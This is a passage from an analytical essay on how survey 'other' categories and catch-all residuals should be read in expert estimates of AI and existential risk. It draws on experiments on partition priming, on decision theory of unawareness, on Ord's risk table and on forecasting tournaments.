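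Partition dependence held up fairly well in a large replication. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) used 603 American participants to repeat four 2003 studies by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. They set their criteria for a successful replication before collecting data.

The original studies changed only the wording of a question. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from a probability of 1/2. If they are asked which day will be the hottest, they think of seven days and start from 1/7. In a more realistic study, participants read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chances. Ding and Feldman report that the original median estimates were 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested many.

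The effect appeared again in most of the judgment tasks, including the one about the job candidate, but it was weaker than in 2003. One question in the first study gave no consistent support for it, and neither did the study in which people chose between bets. The original groups were small, with 32 and 41 people judging the job candidate, so the larger experiment is the better guide to the size of the effect. That experiment used members of the public and did not vary the length of a list, so it only indirectly supports conclusions about a catch-all option in an expert survey.

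Partition dependence persists when people give a range instead of a single number. In two experiments, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it in the lower and upper limits that non-experts gave, even though a wide range would have let them avoid committing to an even split.

### How a longer list changes the residual

People tend to shift their probabilities toward an even split across the entries on a list. This lowers the fixed-baseline residual when new entries divide scenarios already on the list, and can raise it when they name scenarios previously covered by "other".

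Suppose a respondent always believes that scenarios outside the original five have a 20% share, and that the strength of the pull, w, is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. Researchers then add four entries to the original six options. If "other" previously covered these entries, she believes each has a 3% share, which leaves 8% for the rest of "other".

| List | "Other" as she believes it | "Other" as she reports it | Fixed-baseline residual as she reports it |
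|---|---|---|---|
| Original six options | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Ten options, with four refining listed scenarios | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Ten options, with four split off from "other" | 8% | 8.6% | 29% |

In the second row, her residual falls by two points only because there are more options. The fixed-baseline residual doesn't correct for this, because refinements don't count toward it. In the last row, "other" and its four former parts make up half of the options, so an even split would give the group 50%, and the pull toward that share raises the group's total from 19% to 29%.

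The unpacking effect also raises the fixed-baseline residual when scenarios are split off from "other scenarios", because naming the dangers makes them more vivid. If the residual stays level as the list grows, the probability respondents would place outside the original list without this effect may therefore have fallen. A rise in the residual is weak evidence that respondents have become more worried about dangers outside that list.

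Researchers can't reliably correct either the plain or the fixed-baseline residual without knowing how strong these effects are among the people surveyed. To find out, they would need to randomly assign similar respondents to a short or a long list at the same time, as in the doctors' experiment.

### Do AI researchers know what is missing?

Researchers who have spent years reading about AI risk may know what a list of five scenarios leaves out much better than students know the inside of a car. There is good evidence that such knowledge helps. The mechanics moved more of the missing probability to "all other problems" than the students did, and in Ofir's first experiment, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased. Comments in the 2020 survey also show that at least some respondents could recall unlisted scenarios without a reminder.

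But the mechanics, hospitality managers and doctors all underestimated the probability of unlisted causes that they must have met at work. Even practice in thinking about a catch-all category may not remove the bias. People who plan searches for missing persons have to estimate the chance that the person has left the search area. In an exercise with 32 men who had such experience, those who first considered five ways the person could have left gave this possibility a higher probability than those who first considered scenarios inside the area.

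Mechanics also find out what was wrong with each car, so they gradually learn how common each fault is. No AI researcher has seen an existential catastrophe, so they can know what a scenario involves without knowing how often it happens. They may therefore be good at recalling scenarios the list omits but have little basis for estimating their probability.

People in that position are likely to be pulled toward an even split. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models judgments as based on a small number of recalled or imagined examples. It predicts a stronger pull when people know less about the question, which is consistent with earlier experiments. The 2020 respondents had little confidence in their figures, so the pull on them may have been fairly strong, even though many of their answers were far from an even split.

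The experiments are most informative about scenarios that are known but unlisted, because researchers can only remove a cause from a list if they know what it is. They can then check how much probability its removal should have added to "other". For unimagined scenarios, researchers have no full list to compare with. A respondent might leave too little probability for them because nothing specific comes to mind, or too much because she has seen several surprises in a few years and expects more at the same rate. If the 20% median from 2020 is too low, the fault-tree results are a reason to think respondents underweighted scenarios they already knew, but we can't use those results to estimate how much to add for scenarios nobody had thought of.

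## Decision theories that give the unknown a probability

Some economists model a person who knows her list of possibilities may be incomplete, and infer from her choices how likely she thinks it is that something outside the list will happen. This lets them study her allowance for unimagined scenarios even though nobody has a complete list to check it against. If this approach works, a survey respondent who gives 20% to the unknown can mean something definite by it, and there are rules for how her figure may change.

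### A stand-in for the indescribable

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2014) begin with the actions open to a person and the consequences she knows of. They add one more consequence, x, which means "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown consequence, many or none, since she can't know whether anything is missing.

In their example, a patient chooses between an established drug and a newly approved one. Each can succeed, fail or have an effect nobody has heard of. A state of the world specifies what each drug would do, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. The patient can fully describe four of them. In the other five, at least one drug leads to x. A model without x would contain only the four describable states, and the patient would have to be certain that one of them was true.

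Karni and Vierø infer beliefs from choices, so they allow only bets that somebody could settle. Nobody can promise to deliver an unknown consequence in a state where both drugs have familiar effects, because there would be none to deliver. But anyone can check afterwards whether an effect was on the list, so the patient can bet money on that.

Suppose a bet pays $100 if both drugs have only known effects, and nothing otherwise. The patient compares it with a lottery that has a stated chance of paying $100. If she is indifferent when that chance is 80%, the bet and the lottery are worth the same to her:

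P(known) × u($100) + P(unknown) × u($0) = 0.8 × u($100) + 0.2 × u($0)

Here u is the value, or utility, she places on each sum. Since she prefers $100 to nothing, the equation holds only if P(known) is 0.8. She therefore gives the unknown a probability of 20%.

A separate figure, the utility of x, is low if she fears the unknown and high if it excites her. She may bet that the new drug is more likely to succeed and still take the old one, because she worries about unheard-of side effects. Karni and Vierø treat this pattern of choices as evidence that she knows her list is incomplete. A survey form has no separate place for fear, so a respondent who finds unknown dangers especially frightening, but not especially likely, may still raise her answer for "other".

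The consequence x is also narrower than the "other" option in a survey, because it excludes everything the person already knows of. The economist and the engineer both answered 20% for "other", but the economist would put only 1% on x, while the engineer would put all 20% on it. Karni and Vierø also apply the same construction to consequences that a person knows of but has neglected to consider. In that version, x includes consequences she has overlooked, so a bet on x doesn't reveal whether she is worried about forgetting something or about never having conceived of it.

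### After a discovery

In ordinary Bayesian learning, people rule out possibilities and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes the opposite process, in which people discover new possibilities and scale down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. Under this rule, called **reverse Bayesianism**, the old possibilities keep their relative likelihoods, so someone who thought war twice as likely as misuse still thinks so after hearing of a new scenario. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility gets. Karni and Vierø regard this as no worse than Bayesian theory, which doesn't determine anyone's initial probabilities either.

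Once x is part of the model, a discovery can also change a person's sense of ignorance, which is Karni and Vierø's term for how likely she thinks it is that something else remains unknown. Suppose a respondent knows of only two AI catastrophe scenarios, war and misuse. She gives them 50% and 30%, and leaves 20% for the unknown. She then learns of a third scenario and gives it 8%. Each reaction in the table is consistent with the theory, because the ratio of the probabilities of war and misuse stays at 5 to 3.

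| Sense of ignorance | War | Misuse | New scenario | Still unknown | New scenario plus unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 50% | 30% | – | 20% | 20% |
| Falls | 50% | 30% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Stays the same | 45% | 27% | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| Rises | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% | 36% |

Repeating the bet with the longer list distinguishes the three cases. Before the discovery, she was indifferent between a bet that the catastrophe would be one she knew of and a lottery with an 80% chance of the same prize. Now the bet also pays if the new scenario happens. If she prefers the bet to the 80% lottery, her sense of ignorance has fallen. If she is still indifferent, it has stayed the same, and if she prefers the lottery, it has risen.

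Karni and Vierø give historical examples of discoveries that lowered people's sense of how much remained unknown and of others that raised it. When explorers found unsuspected regions of the Earth, fewer remained to be found. The discoveries of atoms and of the structure of DNA settled some questions but opened new fields, so people realized they had known less than they thought. A new AI threat model could have either effect. A variation on a familiar takeover scenario may suggest that the list is nearly complete, while an unfamiliar kind of scenario may suggest that a whole family is missing.

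Rationality therefore doesn't require the residual to shrink. The theory also doesn't require the original scenarios to keep the same total probability when the sense of ignorance falls. If the respondent gave the new scenario 4% and the unknown 8%, war and misuse would rise to 55% and 33%.

However, a rule from Steele and Stefánsson limits which of these reactions she can expect in advance. A person should not expect greater awareness alone to move her figure in either direction, so her current probability should equal the average of those she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she breaks this rule, a bookmaker can offer her bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss. If the respondent had thought the last three rows of the table equally likely, her average for the new scenario and the unknown together would have been (20% + 28% + 36%)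 / 3 = 28%, so she should have given the unknown 28% from the start.

Neither theory spells out what this implies for surveys. If new scenarios keep splitting off from the unknown and receive some probability, a respondent should expect her plain residual to fall on average, although any single discovery may raise it. If the same respondents' residuals stayed level through many such discoveries, then probably either the residuals started too low or naming scenarios inflated the later answers, as in the experiments on unpacking.

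Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule. In their weather example, the person who gives sunshine and cloud 0.4 each may think that, once she can specify the remaining weather, she is equally likely to give sunshine 0.6 and cloud 0.2 or the reverse. The average probability she expects to give each is still 0.4, but she is certain that the ratio between them will change. Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule only where the discovery is not evidence about the possibilities being compared. Some new threat models would be such evidence. For example, a model showing how much damage one person could do with a cheap AI system would give a respondent reason to raise the probability of misuse relative to war.

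### Unknowns that differ between actions and over time

Using a single x assumes that a person has the same attitude to every unknown consequence. In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) drops this assumption because people may hope for pleasant surprises from one action and fear unpleasant ones from another. In one of her examples, someone may expect the unknown consequences of using AI to be good in radiology and bad in warfare.

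Ignoring such differences can make sensible people look irrational. Suppose two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions, but a patient associates one with a welcome unknown effect and the other with a harmful one. She prefers the first vaccine to none, and none to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" would conclude that she contradicts herself, preferring a vaccine to none and also none to a vaccine. Vierø avoids the contradiction by letting the utility of the unknown vary with the action and the state, while still giving the person a single set of probabilities. Vierø's test can show that someone distinguishes between unknowns, but not how many.

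Actions can also differ in how likely they are to lead to something unknown, as the established drug and the new one do. A single residual averages over these differences. Suppose a respondent thinks 60% of AI catastrophes would follow rapid deployment and 40% would follow slow deployment. If unlisted scenarios make up 30% of the catastrophes after rapid deployment and 5% of those after slow deployment, her answer for "other" is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. A policymaker choosing between rapid and slow deployment would want the 30% and 5% figures, which can't be recovered from the 20% alone.

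Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, considers a person who plans over many periods and may discover any number of new consequences in each. She can't yet tell the undiscovered consequences apart, so she plans with a single estimate of how good or bad they will be. After a discovery she may change her plan, yet still think the old one was right given what she was aware of when she made it. Likewise, a respondent who answers 20% in one survey and 30% in the next can still think 20% was right given what she was aware of at the time. In Vierø's application to financial markets, growing awareness makes asset prices and expectations about them more volatile. Residuals may similarly jump when a striking new threat model is published.

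### Ranges in place of a single number

Karni and Vierø get a single probability from the lottery test because they assume a person can rank any two options. Many people can't do this when the options involve the unknown. A respondent might prefer the bet on known scenarios to a 60% lottery, prefer a 90% lottery to the bet, and have no settled preference in between. Her choices then put the probability of the unknown between 10% and 40%.

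Theories with **multiple priors** represent such a person by a set of probability assignments. In Asen Kochov's theory, as Karni and Vierø summarize it, someone who knows that her picture of the world may be incomplete has such a set and updates it by Bayes' rule as the picture becomes more precise. Walker and Dietz also avoid relying on a single probability measure. These theories represent recognized unawareness as the width of a range, which a survey can't record if it asks for one number. A respondent with a range of 18% to 22% and one with a range of 5% to 50% could both write 20%.

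The width of a respondent's range may also change when the number she reports doesn't. Vierø describes a model by Grant, Meneghel and Tourky in which beliefs become imprecise after a discovery and then converge on precise probabilities as the person learns. If a respondent's range widened from 15–25% to 5–35% after she heard of a new scenario, she might report 20% in surveys before and after. Comparing the surveys would show no change, even though she had become much less confident in the figure.

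### Why a catch-all may have no probability

Critics can accept this mathematics and still doubt that a catch-all has a probability worth reporting. Wenmackers and Romeijn object that a catch-all has no content to guide a first probability, and this objection is at least as serious when new evidence arrives.

Philosophers of science have long used catch-alls to leave room for future theories. Steele and Stefánsson mention Abner Shimony's work from 1970 as an example. Updating such a catch-all by Bayes' rule requires its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true:

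P(catch-all | evidence) = P(catch-all) × P(evidence | catch-all) / P(evidence)

Suppose a respondent gives the listed AI scenarios 80% and the catch-all 20%. She then learns that AI systems have begun to hide their mistakes. She would have given this a 50% probability if one of the listed scenarios were going to happen. To update the catch-all, she also needs the probability of this news if the catastrophe will come from something she has never conceived of. If she chooses 10%, the catch-all drops to about 5%. If she chooses 50%, it stays at 20%, and if she chooses 90%, it rises to about 31%. She has no description of the unknown scenario to help her choose.

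Comparing listed scenarios doesn't have this problem. To find out whether war has become more likely relative to misuse, she only needs the likelihoods of those two scenarios. A critic can therefore accept a survey's ratios between listed scenarios and reject its figure for scenarios no one has imagined.

Steele and Stefánsson add that a catch-all may not be well defined. If it means all other ways the world might be, then to define it a person needs a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she can describe. She has no access to such a set, and the idea of one may be incoherent.

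Bets can't show whether a person really has a probability for the unknown, because if she is forced to choose between a bet and a series of lotteries, she will switch from one to the other somewhere, even if she is guessing. Some economists don't ask her for a probability at all. In a theory by Simon Grant and John Quiggin (2015), which Karni and Vierø discuss, she can't say how likely a surprise is, so an answer of 20% from her would have no meaning. She only sorts actions into three groups, ranking those open to good surprises first, those open to no surprises second, and those open to bad surprises last.

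### Replies from experience and from choices

Steele and Stefánsson partly answer their own objection by distinguishing two kinds of catch-all. One covers everything a person has actually left out. The other, the "subjective catch-all", covers the possibilities she suspects she has left out and might later be able to describe. They think she can reason about the subjective catch-all much as she does about any vague possibility. For example, a commuter deciding whether to cycle to work can consider the chance of "some unusual road incident" without imagining each kind.

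A survey's catch-all is in some ways closer to the commuter's vague incident than to "all other ways the world might be". The question is conditional on an AI catastrophe and excludes the listed routes. Respondents also know a good deal about the companies, governments and technology that any unlisted route would probably involve. The objection about missing content is therefore weaker here than against a catch-all that could contain anything.

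A respondent can also base the probability on experience. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people should expect gaps in their awareness when a situation is new or complex, especially if similar situations have surprised them before. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody can list all the side effects, but a policymaker can reason that unforeseen results of major technological change have often been harmful. Advanced AI is also new and complex.

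The allowance should probably be substantial, because most of the scenarios in the 2020 survey had only recently become prominent. "Superintelligence" received roughly 15% in that survey once the means are scaled to total 100%. If an earlier survey had listed only that scenario, a respondent who correctly foresaw the 2020 averages would have given "other" about 85%. This figure overstates how much researchers had failed to imagine, since people could conceive of AI-enabled war and misuse long before the field gave them much attention. But it does show that a short list can leave out much of what experts will later find plausible.

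But a record of new ideas is a weaker guide than a record of events. Karni and Vierø cite a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed for the chance that the next observation will belong to a new species:

P(new species) = 1 / (N + t + 1)

Here N is the number of observations so far and t is the number of known species. After 94 observations of five species, the chance is 1/100. No AI existential catastrophe has occurred, so N is zero, and five known scenarios would give 1/6, or 16.7%, which is an even split over the six options in the 2020 survey. The rule is useful for species because it uses observations, and AI researchers have none to put into it.

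People's choices can also provide evidence. Steele and Stefánsson report a test by the economist Evan Piermont, in which a person reveals that she expects to become more aware if she will pay to postpone a choice even though every plan she can think of is already available. Such behavior makes it hard to claim that expectations about the unknown are meaningless. But it shows only that she has the expectation, which may be poorly founded. Bets on existential catastrophes would also be hypothetical, since nobody could collect after human extinction. A real market in "other" needs a question that somebody will be around to settle. Somebody would also have to decide whether an outcome was on the list, and the 2020 descriptions were too loose for that.

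The replies justify a rough initial figure for the unimagined part of a residual, but they help less with the problem of likelihoods. A respondent who keeps being surprised by new threat models has a reason to raise her figure, because the surprises are direct evidence that the list is incomplete. Most AI news isn't direct evidence about the list, and she has little basis for deciding whether a new benchmark result or a security incident makes an unimagined catastrophe more or less likely than the listed ones.

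### Three readings of an answer of 20%

Suppose a respondent assigns 20% to "other", all of it for scenarios she has not imagined. Under Karni and Vierø's theory, this is an ordinary belief. She should value a prize paid if the catastrophe is one she knows of exactly as much as an 80% chance of the same prize. After the next discovery, she may change her answer to 12% or 28% without contradicting herself.

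If she has multiple priors, her 20% is one point from a range she has not reported. She could give the same answer in a later survey even if the range has widened, or a different answer even if the range is unchanged.

A critic who thinks unimagined scenarios have no probability would set aside the 20% and use only the ratios between the listed scenarios. A scenario with 12% would then have 12/80, or 15%, of the listed total. The critic would still accept a probability for a specific unlisted scenario that a respondent put under "other", since such a scenario has content. Respondents were not asked to separate specific unlisted scenarios from unimagined ones, so the objection affects an unknown share of the 2020 median.

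The range is the most believable reading for most respondents, given how little confidence those in 2020 had in their figures. It also affects how to compare surveys. If each respondent would have accepted any figure from 10% to 30%, their choices within that range are partly arbitrary, though much of that variation will cancel out across 75 people. A longer list or different wording can push everyone in the same direction within the range they accept, and that effect won't cancel out.

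## Residuals in estimates of existential risk from all causes

Some researchers estimate existential risk from all causes, listing AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. Their lists are also incomplete. They can estimate the risk from unlisted causes separately, or readers can subtract the estimates for the listed causes from the total. Either way, the residual is part of total existential risk rather than a share of AI catastrophes.

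Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks had categories called "something unforeseen". Aird's (2020) database of published risk estimates lists Bostrom's total estimate as at least 25%, with no separate figure for the unforeseen part.

### Ord's "other" and "unforeseen" risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each cause, including residual categories, would lead to an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. Most of the causes he listed are anthropogenic, meaning that human activity creates the danger.

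| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a share of his total |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 60% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 20% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 20% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | 0.6% each |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% |
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% |
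| Total | 1 in 6 | |

The shares add up to about 114% because Ord's figures are rounded and more than one of these disasters could happen in the same century. If the causes were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which fits Ord's total of 1 in 6. The two catch-all entries make up 32% of Ord's total, or 28% of the sum of all the entries. They also make up more than half of the risk outside AI, at 5.3 of the remaining 9 percentage points.

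"Other" covers five dangers that Ord names but does not estimate separately: dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. "Unforeseen", at 1 in 30, is an allowance for human-caused dangers that nobody has identified yet.

Ord's allowance covers only unknown dangers, from any human activity, and is a fifth of his total. The median for "other" in the 2020 survey of AI researchers was also a fifth, but the match means little because the survey's category covered only AI and included both known and unknown dangers.

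A 2015 set of estimates by Pamlin and Armstrong includes another variant, "an uncertain risk". According to Aird's database, this category covers scenarios such as physics experiments and the search for extraterrestrial life, which look very unlikely to cause a catastrophe but might be more dangerous than they look. People have already considered these possibilities and may have wrongly dismissed them, so the category doesn't measure unawareness.

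### Evidence about risks nobody has found

Ord has no entry for unforeseen natural risks, and he explained why in episode *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had posed a 1% existential risk in each of them, the chance of surviving this long would be

0.99^2000 ≈ 0.000000002

or about two in a billion. Ord concludes that natural risk must be well below 1% per century, and that the record alone supports a figure under 1 in 2,000. The argument covers dangers that nobody has discovered, because our ancestors had to survive those as well. It assumes that natural risk has not been rising.

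This is a rare case in which evidence limits the size of a residual without anyone having to list its contents. The same reasoning doesn't apply to human-caused risks, because the technologies behind them are at most a few centuries old, and the ones that worry Ord most are still to come. For these, he can only point out that people discovered many of the known risks within the last hundred years, and that he sees no particular sign that new discoveries are running out. He suggested that somebody plot the dates of discovery to check.

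Like the record of new AI threat models, this history supports only a rough figure. Ord gets his 10% estimate for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Critics can dispute either probability, but they can't examine an estimate for unforeseen risks this way because the mechanisms are unknown.

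### Objections to Ord's figures

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird was surprised by how high both catch-all figures were. Ord's estimate for "other" risks is 20 times his estimate for nuclear war, and his estimate for "unforeseen" risks is 33 times as high. Since "other" covers only five risks and totals 2%, at least one of them must account for at least 0.4%, four times the risk from nuclear war. Aird guesses that Ord had dystopias and nanotechnology in mind. He had thought little about these dangers before and did not argue for a higher or lower figure, but his calculation shows that readers can test a catch-all when they know what it contains, as they do for "other" but not for "unforeseen".

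Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Even that seemed too precise to Aird, who thinks uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude may be appropriate. Ord's margin alone puts unforeseen risks anywhere from 1.1% to 10%, or 7% to 39% of the summed risk if his other estimates stay fixed.

Ord treats unforeseen dangers as future risks, so the absence of smaller disasters from them so far is weak evidence against a risk this large. It would be stronger evidence if he had existing technologies in mind.

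Aird also couldn't tell what "unaligned AI" includes. Ord focuses on an AI system seizing control, but also mentions a gradual shift to an AI-controlled future and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. If the 1 in 10 covers only some of these, the rest must be in another entry or missing from the table. A dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power forever could count as misuse of AI or as one of the dystopias under "other". The scope of a catch-all therefore depends on how broadly readers interpret the named entries, as in the 2020 survey.

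### Subtracting the named causes from the total

If a survey asks for the total risk and the risk from each named cause, a residual can be calculated by subtraction even when nobody has stated one. A 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks asked for both for human extinction by 2100. In Aird's database, the median total is 19% and the medians for eight named causes add up to 17.6%, which leaves 1.4%. But the eight causes include both "wars" (4%) and "nuclear wars" (1%). If the 4% already includes nuclear wars, the residual is 2.4%.

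In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast long-run risks and try to persuade one another. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for those dates the organizers rewarded participants who best predicted what the others would say.

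The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. It asked for the total risk independently of the individual causes. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians for superforecasters:

| Risk by 2100 | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 4% |
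| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| Sum of named causes | 0.47% | 7.98% |
| Total, asked separately | 1% | 9.05% |
| Residual by subtraction | 0.53% | 1.07% |
| Residual as a share of the total | 53% | 12% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders were concerned about spreading dangerous information. On these numbers, superforecasters seem to attribute more than half of all extinction risk to causes that had no question of their own. But the arithmetic doesn't support the conclusion that they consider the known dangers survivable and mainly fear something unknown.

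### When a difference of medians matches nobody's belief

Suppose three forecasters estimate the risk from AI and from nuclear war, and each adds exactly 1% for everything else.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| Second forecaster | 6% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Third forecaster | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

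Subtracting the medians for AI and nuclear war from the median total gives 8% − 1% − 1% = 6%, although none of the three respondents puts the risk from other causes above 1%. Subtraction can also give too low a figure. If the three had given AI 4%, 4% and 0%, and nuclear war 4%, 0% and 4%, the median total would be 5% and subtraction would give −3%.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) converted the tournament's forecasts to annual risks and calculated both medians and means across all participants. The residual here includes pathogens, because the main tournament had no question about them.

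| Annual extinction risk | Total | AI, nuclear and other natural causes | Residual | Residual as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From medians | 0.0287% | 0.0142% | 0.0145% | 50% |
| From means | 0.165% | 0.149% | 0.016% | 10% |

Means are safer to subtract, because the difference between two means equals the mean of the individual differences when the same people answer both questions. That is almost true here, with 157 to 163 answers per question, though Grilo left out forecasts of exactly zero. However, a few pessimists largely determine the means. The highest forecast for the total is equivalent to a 96% chance of extinction by 2100 and accounts for about a sixth of the mean.

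Part of the gap between 50% and 10% may be real. The pessimists may attribute nearly all the danger to AI, while a typical forecaster leaves a larger share to other causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also reports that people who were more worried about AI tended to be more worried about pathogens and nuclear weapons. This makes subtracting medians less misleading than in the example. If forecasters had ranked in the same order on every question, subtracting medians would give the residual of the forecaster in the middle. Somebody would have to calculate each forecaster's residual and then take the median to find out how far the tournament was from that case.

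Overlap between causes distorts even an individual's residual. Participants named nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways AI could kill large numbers of people. If someone counts a nuclear war started by an AI system under both "AI" and "nuclear weapons", but only once in the total, their residual will be too small.

The probabilities are also so low that the effect of the question's wording can exceed them. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee expected a weaker effect among the participants, who were more used to such questions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that nobody knows how best to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

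The experts' median for total extinction risk was 6%, which Karger says covers every expert in the project. The 3% for extinction through AI comes from 29 AI experts. Subtracting one from the other would therefore mix nuclear and biology specialists' opinions about total risk with AI specialists' opinions about AI risk.

The disagreement over the total also persisted. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's forecasts in four months of discussion. The two groups' forecasting records don't settle the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and those questions are a weak test of forecasts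 for 2100.

### AI and all other causes in the 2026 panel

A more recent survey avoids the problem with medians by calculating a ratio for each respondent. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the expert group had 339 members. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

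Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any source and the chance of one directly caused by AI. A catastrophe again meant the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave estimates under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

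| Median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of total catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |

With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any source by 2100 was 15%. The shares in the last row are medians of the experts' individual ratios. Because the only two parts are AI and everything else, the median share for everything else is the remainder, about 70% with slow progress and 33% with rapid progress.

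The share of existential risk from other causes drops from 70% to 33% with rapid AI progress, apparently because the risk from AI grows while the risk from other causes barely changes. An expert who gave the median answers for slow progress, 2% for the risk from AI and 30% for AI's share of the total risk, would put the total at 6.7% and other causes at 4.7%. With rapid progress, the total would be 15% and the risk from AI 10%, which leaves 5% for other causes. These figures are rough, because the median answers may not all come from the same expert.

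The 33% is also much broader than Ord's catch-alls because it combines unknown dangers with nuclear war, natural pandemics and every other familiar danger. Its size depends heavily on what respondents consider "directly caused by AI". Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others considered the main non-AI routes substantial dangers in their own right. These two groups might well classify deaths differently if terrorists used an AI system to design a virus.

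### Undescribed dangers inside the entry for AI

None of these residuals can measure how much risk people attribute to AI dangers that nobody has described, because those dangers belong under "AI". For example, some tournament participants argued that advanced AI could develop technologies that no one has yet contemplated and use them to wipe out humanity. Allowing for such unimagined scenarios raises the forecast for AI, not the residual.

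Two LEAP experts could both give 10% to AI catastrophe and 15% to catastrophe from all causes, even if one expects nearly all AI catastrophes to follow a familiar takeover scenario and the other expects half of them to come from something nobody has described. LEAP did ask how AI might cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Those answers are a poor guide to catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, because these could happen in quite different ways.

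Designers of surveys about AI scenarios could still split the catch-all option as Ord's table does, into "other" and "unforeseen" risks. If a later edition of the table gave nanotechnology its own line, only the figure for "other" would have to fall. If somebody discovered a new danger, its probability would come out of "unforeseen", unless the discovery led Ord to raise the total. A single catch-all would shrink in both cases, so readers couldn't tell whether researchers had discovered a new danger or only listed a known one separately.

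Ord drew up the "other" and "unforeseen" categories himself, so he knew what he had put in each. Survey respondents know different scenarios, and one respondent may count as "other" a scenario that another has not foreseen. A survey designer using both categories would have to specify whether "unforeseen" means new to the respondent or new to the field.

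## Prediction markets with an "other" answer

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky set up a play-money prediction market on the website Manifold about what would explain a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Traders buy shares in the possible answers, and according to Manifold, the price of an answer's shares can serve as an estimate of its probability. In this market, titled *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, an outcome is okay if nobody alive at the time dies or suffers another awful fate, and if the future achieves at least 20% of the value it could have had.

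The market is about good outcomes, so its prices aren't evidence about how an AI catastrophe would happen. Its method is useful here because, like the 2020 survey, it combines described scenarios with a catch-all answer. The probability of the catch-all answer kept changing while the list of scenarios stayed the same.

Yudkowsky wrote 15 scenarios, labeled A to O. In scenario E, nobody manages to align the AGI, but its strange motivations happen to produce a universe full of cheerful life. In scenario I, AI progresses gradually enough for researchers to solve each critical problem with what they have already learned. The catch-all answer is "Something wonderful happens that isn't well-described by any option listed", with a warning that its meaning may change if other options are added. A joke answer brings the total to 17, so an even split of probability would give each about 6%.

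Yudkowsky also warns in the market's description that splitting an okay outcome into 15 stories can make it seem too likely, because of the unpacking effect. The market doesn't measure the total chance of an okay outcome, but the same effect would raise the probabilities of its detailed stories relative to the vague catch-all.

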